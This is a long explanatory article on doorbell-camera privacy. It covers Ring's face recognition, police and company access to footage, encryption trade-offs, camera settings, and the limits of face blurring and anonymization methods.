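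Meari makes cameras that other companies sell under names such as Arenti, Boifun and ieGeek. It said it had fixed the main problem, but Consumer Reports' *Report Sparks Security Concerns About Meari Technology Baby Monitors* warned that owners also needed to update their devices, and that some might not be able to. Meari told Consumer Reports that the products it supplied to the American market posed no security risk, but did not provide a list of the brands, despite repeated requests. At the time, nobody had issued a recall or safety warning.

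An owner might therefore not realise that the warning applied to their monitor. A babysitter would be even less likely to realise, since they would need to remember the brand and then find out which company made the monitor. Nobody in this case had an evident duty to tell the babysitter, and Consumer Reports addressed its advice to parents who owned the monitors.

In a later, smaller intrusion, attackers compromised more than 14,500 cameras made by Dahua, another Chinese manufacturer, between 17 June and 22 July, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026). Most were in Ukraine and Russia. The figure is again a count of cameras, with no breakdown between homes and businesses.

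### What someone could do with a stolen faceprint

People often compare a stolen faceprint with a stolen password, but nobody can change their face. The courier also cannot keep their face secret, because they have to show it at every door. They use the same face everywhere, whereas a careful person has a different password for each account.

But a stolen faceprint is a list of numbers useful mainly for comparison, unlike a stolen password, which a thief can use to enter an account. It would not normally unlock the courier's phone, because the phone uses its own recognition system and requires a live face.

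A stolen faceprint is most dangerous when the thief can also use the model that produced it. The thief could run a named photograph of the courier, perhaps from social media, through the model and compare the result with the stolen faceprint. In the earlier three-number example, the courier's two faceprints scored 0.96, well above the 0.7 threshold. With a match like this, the thief could put a name to a profile that the owner had left unnamed.

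A collection from many households would reveal more. If the courier passes 30 cameras a day and one company's model produced all the faceprints, a thief could link the courier's profiles from those cameras. With the visit times as well, the thief could reconstruct much of the courier's route, which no single owner could do from their own library.

Faceprints from different models are usually not directly comparable, because the numbers in each list have different meanings. Suppose another company's model measured the same three features as the first but listed them in a different order. The courier's faceprint of (0.6, 0, 0.8) might then appear as (0, 0.8, 0.6). The score between the two would be:

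*0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48*

This is below the threshold, so the software would treat the two lists as belonging to different people even though they came from the same face. Real models differ in more complicated ways than the order of their numbers, but someone with enough faces processed by both models might still be able to work out how to convert one kind of faceprint into the other.

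After a leak, a company can switch to a new model and recompute its customers' profiles, which would make the stolen faceprints much less useful for searching the new libraries. This is the nearest equivalent to resetting a password, but it does not stop someone from using a copy of the old model or comparing the stolen faceprints with old data.

It also does not help if the thief has the face images, which Ring keeps alongside the faceprints. A thief could run any face recognition model on those images, or on a clear enough clip, including a better model released years later. A company that says it stores faces only as "mathematical templates" should also say whether it keeps the pictures, for how long, and whether the same people can open both the pictures and the templates.

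## Deciding whether police and neighbours may search the footage

The owner or the company can also deliberately share a clip of the courier, for example to help solve a crime. This can happen in four ways, and different people decide whether to share it in each case.

| Route | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An owner posts or hands over a clip | The owner | The owner's own judgement |
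| Police ask owners through an app | Each owner in the area | Owners can ignore the request |
| Police compel the company | A court, or the company in an emergency | The law, and whether the company can decrypt the video |
| The company searches many cameras at once | The company, through its design and default settings | What the software can look for, and which owners turn it off |

A courier has no say in whether police and neighbours may search the footage. The decision affects a courier more than it affects a friend who visits one house, because clips from many doorbells can show where the courier went during a working day.

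### Clips that owners share themselves

An owner can show a clip to a police officer, send it to a neighbour or post it on Ring's Neighbors app, which police departments also use. The police department in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, joined in August 2026 (dougraflik, 2026, *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform*). A month later Ring launched a version spelled "Neighbours", apparently for Britain. It is free and open to people who don't own a Ring device (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*).

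Owners cannot reliably take back a clip once other people have it. Ring says in its white paper that its new encryption does not cover videos that owners post on Neighbors or send as share links.

Calacci and colleagues mapped where people use Neighbors, but posts don't reliably show where cameras are, since one active user can post more than a whole street of users who rarely post. An accurate map would need Ring's data, and Ring tells police that it would object to a subpoena for a list of all its devices in a city. This protects owners but makes it hard for anyone else to find out where the cameras are concentrated.

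### How police came to ask through the app

By 2019, Ring had partnerships with hundreds of American police departments and gave them talking points and press release templates, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. In July 2022, Senator Edward Markey's office published Ring's figure of 2,161 law enforcement agencies on the platform, more than five times as many as in November 2019.

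Police first asked Ring users for footage by email. According to the EFF, an officer selected an area on a map, and the system sent a request to every Ring user inside it. In June 2021 Ring replaced these private emails with public posts in its Neighbors app, through a tool called Request for Assistance. Owners could refuse both kinds of request. Ring ended the tool in January 2024, which Black Enterprise attributes to a backlash over privacy. An earlier Gizmodo report says only that Ring's spokesperson did not comment on the reason.

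Police requests returned the next year through Axon, the company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. Ring's founder, Siminoff (2025), in *Ring announces plans to work with Axon to bring Community Request service*, announced the plan on 22 April 2025, and the feature launched that September, as WBUR (2025) reported. It works like this:

1. An officer marks the incident on a map in Axon's software and draws a boundary around it.
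2. The officer enters an investigation code, which every request must have, and sets the period of interest.
3. Ring posts the request publicly in Neighbors and notifies camera owners inside the boundary.
4. Any video an owner chooses to share goes into Axon's evidence system.

Police cannot see who ignored a request, and owners can turn off the notifications. Hiding refusals protects owners, who might otherwise worry about looking unhelpful. It does less to protect the people in the footage, because police need only one owner with a useful view to say yes.

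Suppose the courier passes several cameras during the period in a request, and each owner decides independently whether to share. If a proportion *q* of owners agree and *n* cameras recorded the courier, the chance that police receive at least one clip is:

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

| Share of owners who agree | 1 camera | 10 cameras | 30 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% |
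| 30% | 30% | 97% | Over 99% |

These percentages are invented, and real neighbours may influence each other's decisions. Still, if one owner in ten agrees, someone who passes 30 cameras will almost certainly appear in the police's collection. That helps a detective looking for a witness, but it also means that the owners who refuse do very little to protect the courier.

### Whether the Flock partnership ended

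In October 2025 Ring announced a second partner, Flock Safety, which supplies police with number-plate readers. The partnership would have let agencies send Community Requests from Flock's software, according to Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*.

Ring and Flock Safety cancelled their planned Community Requests integration on 12 February 2026. Ring (2026) said it would have needed much more time and resources than expected. The integration never launched, so Flock received no customer videos through it, as Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) confirms.

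Ring announced the cancellation after a backlash against a Super Bowl advert for another of its features, according to *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Ring's explanation leaves this out. The expense of the project and the bad publicity could both have contributed. The cancellation removed one supplier, but police can still make requests because Community Requests still runs through Axon.

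The American digital rights group Fight for the Future also objects to Axon. Its *Ring = ICE* points to the company's ties to the US border agency and advises owners to turn their cameras off at Halloween, when many children and parents come to the door. Those ties are a reason to ask who can open footage once Axon stores it, but they do not show that border officers have received doorbell video through Axon.

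### What police can get from Ring without the owner

Police can also ask the company for data. Under Ring's law enforcement guidelines, the company may give police in the United States account details, such as names, addresses and billing information, in response to a subpoena, which often involves no substantive review by a judge. It requires a search warrant for content, such as videos. The guidelines do not classify faceprints or the written descriptions of clips as either account details or content, although police could learn a lot about a visitor from both.

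Ring received 536 search warrants in 2019. According to Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* (2020), it answered 287 in full and 136 in part, so police got at least some information from 79% of them. In the first half of 2023, Ring received more than 2,000 official requests of all kinds and handed over video in response to 40% of them, according to the earlier Gizmodo report. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the second covers subpoenas too, and the first counts answers that included no video.

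Ring normally tells the account owner before it answers a legal demand, but does not say that it tells anyone else in the video. Police can also have Ring preserve a clip for 90 days and can extend this once, so a recording may be kept longer than the storage period the owner chose.

In an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury, Ring may give police video without a warrant or the owner's consent. Ring first published a figure for such cases in a letter to Senator Markey dated 1 July 2022, which gave 11 so far that year (Fortune, 2022). The EFF objected that police and Ring decide when an emergency justifies access. These cases are few compared with warrants, but mistakes are harder to correct because no judge reviews the decision first and the owner usually learns of it only afterwards.

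Amazon ended in-app police requests for Ring footage in 2024, but it still gives police video in emergencies without a warrant. Amazon told The Verge that trained professionals review each emergency request, and gave kidnapping and attempted murder as examples. Google also gives police Nest video in emergencies without a warrant.

Ring's new default encryption should reduce what the company can hand over. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo that police with a valid demand would get account information and encrypted video files for customers who use the encryption. To watch the videos, police would need a key from somewhere else, perhaps the owner's phone.

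Fight for the Future calls the change a big improvement but says police could still get footage during the 24 hours that Ring holds its copy of the keys. Ring's statement to Gizmodo makes no exception for those hours. Its white paper describes a sealed part of the cloud that releases keys only for features active on the owner's account. But Ring built this restriction and runs the services that use the keys, so a court might still try to make it open a recent clip. The new protection applies only to new recordings, so a household that keeps video for 180 days could have almost six months of older clips that Ring can still open when the household switches.

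### The Nest video that investigators recovered

Recordings may also survive when people think they are gone. Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, went missing from her Arizona home on 1 February 2026. Someone had removed the Nest doorbell camera from her front door. According to Fortune (2026), the local sheriff said the camera disconnected just before 2 a.m. and its software later detected movement, but no video was available, partly because Guthrie had no active subscription. The sheriff believed newer data had overwritten it, according to WBHM's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage*.

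On 10 February the FBI released video of a masked person at the door. The agency's director said investigators had recovered the video from "residual data located in backend systems". Google had retrieved the data, according to another Fortune report.

Neither the FBI's statement nor its director's explained how. In general, a storage system may delete a file by removing its index entry and marking the space as free. The data then remains until the system overwrites it. Cloud services also make temporary and duplicate copies, which may disappear at different times.

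Guthrie's case shows that a company's servers can still contain video that the owner cannot open. It doesn't show that Google can recover every clip, or that Google meant to keep this one. Investigators worked for days, and the FBI's statement, quoted by TechRadar, described footage that might have been "lost, corrupted, or inaccessible". There is no sign that Guthrie deleted the video, so the case is better evidence about video a service was not supposed to save than about clips that owners delete.

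A company can make deletion more reliable by destroying the encryption key as well as the file. Ring says the database holding its copies of the new keys has no backups, so Ring would be unable to decrypt any leftover video after 24 hours, though someone with the owner's phone still could.

Deleting footage more thoroughly would protect the courier from a copy surviving unexpectedly. It might also have left the Guthrie investigators without the picture of the person at the door. Designers have to decide how thoroughly to delete footage before they know which kind of case will come up.

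### How Search Party looks for a dog

Ring introduced Search Party in the autumn of 2025 to look for lost dogs, and a Super Bowl advert the following February made it famous. Its searches begin with a picture, whereas police requests and warrants usually begin with a place and time.

Someone whose dog is missing posts a photograph in the Ring app. Software then compares the dog with animals in recordings from nearby outdoor cameras. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner receives the photograph and their own clip, and decides whether to share the clip. The search stops after a few hours unless the person who started it says they are still looking, according to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*.

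Search Party is on by default. It uses stored, motion-triggered clips, not live video, according to Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works*. In June 2026 the feature was available only in the United States, but Ring's current help page also lists the United Kingdom. The same page describes Fire Watch, which looks for smoke and flames during wildfires.

Interviewed by pogueman in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, Siminoff called the backlash against the feature an overreaction by people who did not necessarily know how it worked, since owners have to share each clip themselves. More than 100 customers got their dogs back in the first 90 days, which fits the advert's claim of more than one a day, though some of those dogs would probably have come home anyway.

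That account of the sharing is accurate, but the software has already searched an owner's clips by the time the owner can say no. The dog walker in the clip has not agreed to any of this, and an owner who has never opened the settings has not meaningfully agreed to the search.

### Whether it could look for a person

In October 2025, Siminoff told staff in an email that Ring had introduced Search Party "first for finding dogs" and described a future in which the company could "zero out crime in neighborhoods". 404 Media quoted the email in February 2026 in *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. In an earlier article, 404 Media had warned that a modified version of Search Party could look for suspected criminals or undocumented immigrants.

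TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* reports that Ring denied the email revealed a plan for mass surveillance. Ring had already told The Verge that Search Party was built for a particular purpose and could not currently search for people. The email is good evidence that Siminoff wanted to go beyond finding dogs, but weaker evidence of a plan to search for faces, because a company could try to reduce crime in other ways.

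Ring already has most of the technology it would need to search neighbours' cameras for a particular person. Search Party sends one query to many households' cameras, but its software matches dogs and cannot identify a courier. Familiar Faces can, so Ring would mainly need to connect the two features.

Before Familiar Faces launched, the EFF asked Amazon whether Ring could find every camera that had detected a particular person, in the past or in real time. Amazon answered "No." That answer applies to searching for a face across all of Ring's cameras with the technology Ring had at the time. It does not cover a warrant for one household's video, or a search for a red jacket or a white van. Amazon also did not say whether Ring could search some of its cameras, such as those in one town, or promise never to build a way to search them all.

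Ring could change its design in at least two ways:

- **One index:** Ring could copy the faceprints from every household into a single searchable database. This would end the "database isolation" that Amazon describes.
- **One query, many libraries:** Ring could send the wanted faceprint to each household's library, compare it there and collect only the matches. The libraries could stay separate, so isolation alone would not prevent this.

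Ring's new encryption would limit searches of old video, because after 24 hours Ring cannot fetch a key from the owner's phone, which sends one only when the owner does something that requires it. But the white paper covers video, and a search of the face libraries might not need any video. End-to-end encryption offers more protection because Familiar Faces, Ring's face recognition feature, does not work with it.

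A search this wide would also produce false matches. Suppose police searched for the courier in 10,000 full libraries of 50 profiles each, or 500,000 profiles in all. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the search would return about 50 wrong profiles. If the courier was in 30 libraries, most of the results would be wrong even if the software found all 30. With a rate of 1 in a million, the expected number of wrong profiles would fall to 0.5. More accurate software would make the search more useful to police, but it would also reveal more about the courier.

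### Evidence that sharing solves crimes

The best argument for sharing footage with police is that it saves time. Officers can spend hours knocking on doors to ask who has a camera, and Axon's *Building safer communities together* (2025) argues that a digital request reaches the same people in moments. A request may also be less intrusive than a search of everyone's video, since the owner can review the clips first and send only the relevant ones.

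Ring's main example is the shooting near Brown University in December 2025. Providence police sent a Community Request, and within hours seven neighbours had shared 168 videos. Ring says one of the videos revealed a new key witness, who helped police identify the suspect's vehicle and solve the case. If so, it is hard to argue that those neighbours should have withheld their videos.

However, seven people sent an average of 24 videos each, and Ring credits one of those videos with the breakthrough. The others may have helped in smaller ways, but they probably also showed many people who had nothing to do with the shooting. Images of those people are now in a police evidence system, where the camera owner's storage settings no longer apply.

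The EFF's older objection concerns less serious or more contested cases. Even when an owner refuses a request, police can use a warrant to get the video from Amazon, and it may then be used in an immigration case or to monitor a protest. Owners who bought a doorbell camera to watch for parcels may not want to help with either.

Ring chose the Brown University case because it went well. Judging the system also requires knowing how many requests produced nothing, how many led police to the wrong person, and how often officers would have found the video by knocking on doors. Ring posts every Community Request publicly, so researchers could take a random sample and ask the police departments what came of each one.

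A camera can help police solve a burglary it did not prevent, so the claim that cameras prevent crime needs separate evidence. Researchers could compare changes in burglary rates after police departments joined Neighbors with changes in similar towns whose departments had not joined. They would have to account for cameras already in use, since Fond du Lac's doorbells were recording long before its police joined.

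## Limiting what the camera records and recognises

An owner who collects less protects couriers and people on the pavement from police, neighbours and thieves, who can only obtain recordings that exist. The owner can start by adjusting the camera itself.

### Pointing the camera away from the pavement

Suppose the example doorbell is 1.2 m above the ground, the height Ring recommends, and points straight ahead. If an adult's face is about 1.6 m up, a passer-by's face at the near edge of the pavement, 2 m away, is 11 degrees above the level of the camera, and the face of a caller at the door, 70 cm away, is 30 degrees above it. Tilting the doorbell down would therefore cut off callers' faces before those of passers-by.

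Turning the doorbell sideways can also make it record more of the pavement. With a 90-degree view, it covers 4 m of the pavement's near edge when it faces straight out, but 8 m when it is turned 30 degrees, because it then films along the street. People at the far end would be too far away for Ring to recognise, but the doorbell would still record them.

A separate camera above the door works better. If it is 2.5 m up and the top edge of its view slopes down at 30 degrees, it can film a caller's whole body but only the lowest 1.35 m of someone on the near edge of the pavement. This keeps most adults' faces out of view, but not small children's. But it films callers from a steeper angle, and Ring says cameras mounted higher recognise people only when they come closer.

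To test the camera's position, one person can walk along both edges of the pavement while another saves a clip. They should repeat the walk with a child or someone crouching to a child's height.

### Privacy zones and motion zones

A privacy zone blacks out part of the picture. According to Ring's *Understanding Privacy Zones*, the app neither shows nor records that area, and nobody can recover footage of it later. The owner can set up to two zones per device by adjusting a box over each area. Three Ring models lack the feature: the first Video Doorbell and two cameras that pan and tilt. On a camera that turns, a fixed black patch would cover a different part of the street each time the camera moved.

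On the example doorbell, a black band across the picture from 31 degrees below level to 17 degrees above would hide anyone up to 1.8 m tall on the pavement. The ground nearer the house would stay visible, so the owner could still check for parcels. An adult caller's face would appear above the band, but only in the last metre of the path. The face of a child or a wheelchair user might stay hidden even at the door, since it could be level with the camera.

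Privacy zones can also interfere with detection. *Configure Privacy Zones for video devices*, a help page from the security company Alarm.com, suggests covering public sidewalks but tells owners to check that the zones do not disrupt the video analysis software. On Ring cameras, movement inside a privacy zone can still set off an alert, according to CyberGuy's *Amazon offers advice to Ring users with angry neighbors*. Privacy zones also don't block sound from the sidewalk. Owners can turn off sound recording separately, but this removes the sound from every clip.

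Owners draw a motion zone in much the same way, but it determines what starts an event, and the clip may then show the whole picture. Google calls its version Activity Zone. Google's *Set up and use Activity Zones* gives the example of a zone around a door. When someone walks through, the owner gets a notification and an event is added to the video history.

Suppose the owner draws a motion zone around the path and leaves out the pavement. The courier walks up the path, and the doorbell saves a 30-second clip. Anyone who passes behind the courier during those 30 seconds is also in the clip. If the 200 daily passers-by are spread evenly over 16 hours and each takes about 3 seconds to cross the view, the clips of the 8 daily callers will record about one passer-by a day, or roughly 330 a year.

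| Setting | Video saved each day | Passers-by recorded each day |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | 24 hours | 200 |
| Events anywhere in the picture | Up to 104 minutes | 200 |
| Events in a motion zone on the path | 4 minutes | About 1 |
| The same, with a privacy zone over the pavement | 4 minutes | None, if the zone hides everyone |

The motion zone removes nearly all the passers-by in this example, so it is well worth setting. It does much less if the camera also records continuously, because the zone then only marks events in a recording that includes everyone. On a busier street, or with longer clips, more passers-by would appear behind each caller.

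The table also shows that recording only on events does little by itself when most movement is on the pavement. The camera may also start late or miss something, such as a person who approaches slowly in the dark. The owner can test this by walking up the path at different speeds, by day and at night, and then walking past without turning in. Only the walks up the path should produce clips. To test a privacy zone, the owner should play back a saved clip as well as check the live view.

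### Prompting owners to mask their neighbours

Many owners will not look for these settings unless the app brings them up. *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy* (Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2022) proposes a feature called Neighborly Settings that would bring them to owners' attention. Owners would mark a neighbour's garden, windows or entrance, and the camera would neither record that area nor send alerts about it. This is the reverse of a motion zone, which marks where owners want alerts.

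Nest's privacy guidelines already asked owners to "Follow the golden rule", but the researchers doubted that anyone read them. They knew from earlier interviews that some owners used motion zones to protect their neighbours. A prompt during set-up might lead more owners to do this, and a company could build most of it from existing privacy zones by suggesting where to put them.

One of the 11 people who evaluated the team's designs wanted to protect a neighbour's privacy, but preferred blurring the neighbour's property to blocking it "because I can see what's happening". Those wishes conflict, because a blurred garden still shows the camera's owner when the neighbour is outside and roughly what they are doing. An app that offers both options should explain this difference.

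### Keeping clips for less time

Storing footage for less time limits how much a leak, a warrant or a curious owner can reveal. Cutting the example doorbell's storage from 180 days to a week would reduce the number of stored visits from 1,440 to 56.

Saqib and colleagues point out that bystanders may want recordings deleted automatically after a short period, while owners may find it inconvenient to lose them. If clips are deleted after a week, an owner who returns from a two-week holiday to find a broken window would have no video from the first week. The owner could set a longer period for the holiday and shorten it afterwards.

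The owner can test the retention setting by noting the date of a clip and looking for it the day after it should expire, on every phone that can open the camera's app. A new setting may apply only to new recordings, so the owner should also check the oldest clips and delete them by hand if necessary. The face library should be checked separately, since a named profile can remain after the clips are gone.

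### Why Ring's recognition conflicts with end-to-end encryption

End-to-end encryption prevents the company from viewing the clips it stores, but it also prevents the company's servers from analysing them. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) describes this as the obvious limitation of the method. It matters little for backups and private messages, which a server only has to store or deliver. It is a bigger problem for face recognition, because the model needs the original image to compute a faceprint and the server has only an encrypted copy.

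According to Ring's August 2026 white paper, each camera has an encryption group, made up of the camera and the phones, tablets and browsers that may open its video. Under Ring's new default encryption, the group also has a "cloud member", which lets Ring's servers obtain keys for features such as video search. When an owner turns on end-to-end encryption, the app removes the cloud member and the group switches to new keys that the servers never receive. Ring's cloud cannot add itself back, because only the owner's apps and browsers have permission to do that.

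An owner who turns on Ring's end-to-end encryption loses Familiar Faces, video search, written descriptions, cloud-based alerts and the ability to share the camera with other users. Consumer Reports also lists 24/7 recording, but that seems to apply to the older version of the encryption, since Ring's white paper says continuous recording still works with the new one. Owners can choose encryption for each camera separately, for instance on an indoor camera but not on the doorbell.

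Some Ring owners cannot use end-to-end encryption because older cameras cannot encrypt video themselves, so Ring encrypts it when it reaches the company's servers. Others may not know the option exists. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* notes that the setting is off by default and that the set-up process does not explain the difference between the two kinds of encryption.

Owners can check the setting by turning it on and waiting for the next visitor. If a written description of the visit still arrives, either that camera is not using end-to-end encryption or something in the home generated the description. Ring also offers an optional way to verify which devices are in the group.

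### Recognising faces before encrypting the video

A company can avoid the conflict between encryption and face recognition by recognising faces on a device that is already allowed to access the unencrypted video. The camera has the picture before encryption, so it could compute a faceprint, compare it with those stored in its memory and attach the result to the clip. It would then encrypt the clip and result together before uploading them, so the server would never need a key.

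Apple's design, in which a home hub does this work, shows that the approach is practical. The expense is mostly equipment. According to Parks Associates' *Apple AI Update Targets Cross-Brand Video Experiences*, Apple's newest camera features require a compatible camera, a home hub, an iCloud+ subscription and devices that support Apple's AI. A camera that did everything itself would not need a hub, but it would need a faster processor and might drain its battery sooner.

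Ring does not currently offer owners this combination. Familiar Faces also does not work with Ring Edge, the company's option for keeping video at home. Ring could probably run recognition on its newer cameras, which already encrypt video before sending it, if their processors can handle the model.

Owners can test a claim that a camera recognises faces locally by disconnecting the home from the internet, leaving the wifi on, and asking a friend who has a profile to come to the door. If the friend's name appears in the history after the connection returns, the owner would still need to know when the label was added, because the camera could have saved the clip and sent it to a server later. The test also cannot rule out that the camera sends copies elsewhere when it is online. Checking for those requires measuring what it uploads, as the eufy case showed.

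What the owner learns about the courier depends instead on what the software does with a face it does not know.

### Four ways to treat an unknown face

In the earlier three-number example, the courier's faceprint matched neither stored profile on the first Tuesday, and the system saved it as C. A designer could have chosen any of four ways to handle the unmatched faceprint.

**Storing an unnamed profile** is the most convenient option for the owner and reveals the most about the courier. Ring does this, and the system in the example did it with C.

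If the software deletes a faceprint as soon as it finds no match, a courier who comes on two Tuesdays is an unfamiliar face both times.

This treatment limits storage but does not reduce the number of faceprints the software computes. If all 8 daily callers show their faces, the example doorbell computes at least 2,920 faceprints a year under either treatment. The company or the owner can also recompute the courier's faceprint from a stored clip, so discarding the faceprint fully protects the courier only once the clip is deleted too.

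**Cameras could recognise only people who enrolled themselves.** A friend who wanted the doorbell to recognise them could add their face from their own phone and remove it at any time. The owner could no longer attach a name to a courier's face unless the courier had enrolled. The rule would inconvenience households with many relatives, and someone would have to decide who may enrol a child.

The software still has to compute a stranger's faceprint. A designer could avoid some of this scanning by having enrolled people's phones signal when they are nearby, and computing faceprints only when the camera detects a signal. The software would then not compute the courier's faceprint unless they arrived at the same time as an enrolled friend of the household.

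The software can **blur everyone who is not enrolled**. It compares each face as before, then blurs it in the recording unless it finds a match. This is the only one of the four that hides the courier's face from the owner. It also makes errors more visible. If the software misses a match, it blurs the owner's sister, and if it makes a false match, it leaves a stranger's face clear. With the match threshold at 0.6 instead of 0.7, it would have matched the courier to B and left the courier's face clear.

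| Treatment | Computes the courier's faceprint? | Keeps it? | What the owner sees on the second Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store an unnamed profile | Yes | Yes | The same unnamed face as last week |
| Compare and discard | Yes | No | An unfamiliar face |
| Enrolled people only | Yes, unless another signal comes first | No | An unfamiliar face |
| Blur everyone else | Yes | No | A person with a blurred face |

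A camera can avoid computing the courier's faceprint only if it never compares faces. Such a camera could blur every face it detects, including the owner's, or leave every face clear and send a plain "Person" alert.

An owner can test how a camera handles unrecognised faces by having a volunteer with no profile visit twice, a week apart. If the volunteer appears in the library after the first visit, the system stores unnamed profiles. If not, the owner can name the volunteer after the second visit and filter the history by that name. If the first visit appears in the results, the system either kept a hidden faceprint or computed a new one from the old clip.

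### The paradox in Do Not Facetrack

The treatments above put the burden on people who want the camera to recognise them. Do Not Facetrack, another of Pierce and colleagues' proposals, would instead put it on people who don't want to be recognised. They could require other people's security cameras to blur their faces automatically.

To blur only the people who have opted out, a camera must be able to identify them. To do this by face, it would have to compute a faceprint for everyone who came close enough and compare it with a register of people who had opted out. Those who most disliked face recognition would have to provide a faceprint to avoid it, and every participating camera, or a server acting for all of them, would need access to the register.

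*BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes an earlier system, Cardea, that used face recognition to apply preferences people had registered in advance. The problem was that this created a central database of sensitive biometric data.

A large register would also fail for a simpler reason. With a false match rate of 1 in a million per faceprint, a stranger compared with a million registered people would falsely match at least one of them about 63% of the time:

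*1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

The camera would blur most people, whether or not they had registered to opt out. Raising the match threshold would reduce the number blurred by mistake, but the camera would then miss more of the people who had registered.

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou avoid the register by letting bystanders signal their wishes without identifying themselves. They built a system on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone and tested three signals. The first is a swipe of the hand across the face, which needs no equipment and takes about 0.16 seconds to register but works only up to 3 m away. The second is a small LED that flashes a coded message. The third is a radio tag that uses ultra-wideband, a technology that measures the direction and distance of a transmitter. The tag works in any light but takes about 2 seconds. The phone also checks that each signal comes from close to the right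 face, so that one person cannot easily answer for another.

In a preliminary user study, participants strongly preferred the tag because it was discreet. But a pedestrian crosses the example doorbell's view in about 3 seconds, so a tag that takes 2 seconds to work would leave their face unblurred for most of that time. A doorbell could solve this by holding each clip briefly and blurring it before saving it. The swipe would be fast enough, but a courier carrying a parcel in both hands couldn't make it.

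With all three signals, people who object still have to do something at every camera, and two of the signals require a device. A tag that broadcast the same code everywhere would also let cameras track the person carrying it without using their face, so the code would have to change often. Blurring everyone by default would avoid these problems but reduce the camera owner's security.

### Whether the owner needs the unknown face

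An owner might reply that they bought the camera to recognise strangers. They already know what their sister looks like, so storing her face but not a burglar's seems backwards.

That is a good argument for keeping video of strangers, but a weaker one for keeping their faceprints. If someone steals a parcel, an ordinary clip shows the thief's face to the owner, the police and a court, whether or not software has measured it. The first three treatments all allow the owner to keep that clip.

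Without a faceprint, the owner can't search by face and would have to look through old clips to find out whether the thief had visited before. With a week's storage and 30-second clips, the example doorbell's callers produce 28 minutes of video, which is manageable. With 180 days of storage, they produce 12 hours. The owner can narrow this down if they know roughly when the thief might have come.

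A compromise is to run face recognition only when the owner starts a search after an incident. The software would compute a faceprint from the clip of the thief, compare it with faces in the stored video and delete all the results afterwards. It would still compute the courier's faceprint, but only during such a search instead of at every delivery.

Software without face recognition may still be able to find a particular person. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) found that a general image search model had learned to pick out the same person in different pictures, an ability the researchers then tried to remove. Their strongest combination of safeguards cut the model's score for finding people to 1.7%, where 100% is perfect, but also lowered its score for finding other things by 7.9 percentage points. A company that offers to search video for objects, such as a white van, should therefore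 test whether the same tool can also follow a person, such as the courier driving it.

The objection is hardest to answer for the fourth treatment, because a camera that permanently blurs everyone who is not enrolled will blur a burglar's face as well as a courier's. That may suit an owner who only wants to know when a parcel has come, but probably not one who relies on the footage as evidence. Reversible methods, which hide a face but allow someone to restore it later, might help.

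### How well blurring hides people

Blurring is less secure than it looks. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, who work at Meta, tested ordinary Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The averages still contain much of the original information. An attacker who knows the blurring method *G* and its settings *p* can look for the picture that comes closest to producing the blurred image *y*:

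*x\* = the image x that minimises ‖y − G(x, p)‖*

The attacker starts with a guess, blurs it, measures how far the result is from the blurred image and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. Repeating this recovered enough detail to break the protection, even with the rounded, approximate versions of blur in widely used software. The test assumed a very well-informed attacker, but a camera company uses the same software in thousands of homes, so its settings might not stay secret for long.

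Pixelation was safer because it discards information. It divides the face into blocks and fills each with its average colour. At 2 m, a face in the example doorbell's picture is about 154 pixels wide and 192 tall, or nearly 30,000 pixels. Reduced to 8 blocks by 8, it would keep only 64 colours. A black box keeps nothing of the face and was the safest method in the study, but it made the pictures least useful for training other software, especially software that recognises body poses. For most tasks, the loss from pixelation was small.

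None of these methods hides the rest of the person. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is covered but whose shirt and number are not. A courier's uniform, van and delivery time could be just as revealing to someone on the same street. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of the field, describes studies of office video in which moderate blur let viewers see posture and activity without learning who was there. In video of people working from home, blur weak enough to show those things failed to hide identity, because people could still be recognised from movement and context. The home study dates from 2006, according to the reference list of *Beyond Inference Intervention* (2025), but better software since then has not made it harder to recognise someone familiar by their walk or their dog.

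Replacing the face with an artificial one works better against face recognition. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026) compared 17 methods and concluded that effective protection has to change the features that identify someone, and that damaging the image in general or making changes too small to see is not enough. Methods that protect less tend to preserve more of what other software can read from a face, such as age. One method preserved the faint colour changes that reveal a person's pulse so well that heart-rate estimates were as accurate as on the original video.

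*NullFace* (2025) presents a method that can replace the whole face in a photograph. Software re-identified about 0.1% of people in two collections of photographs processed with it, and only about 0.3% after the researchers tried to reverse the process.

*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) tested methods that disguise a face and can later restore it. On untouched photographs, three recognition models correctly matched between 91% and 99.6% of pairs, with the threshold set so that 0.1% of strangers would match by chance. After three earlier methods had disguised the faces, the models matched between 0.1% and 1.7% of pairs, and the lowest of those rates is what chance alone would produce. Restoring the faces was less reliable. One of the three methods failed to produce a face that the models could identify, and another needed extra stored data to do so. An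 owner might therefore be unable to restore a burglar's face. Someone would also have to control the restoration, and if that were the owner, the household could still identify a courier whose face had been disguised to protect it from hackers.

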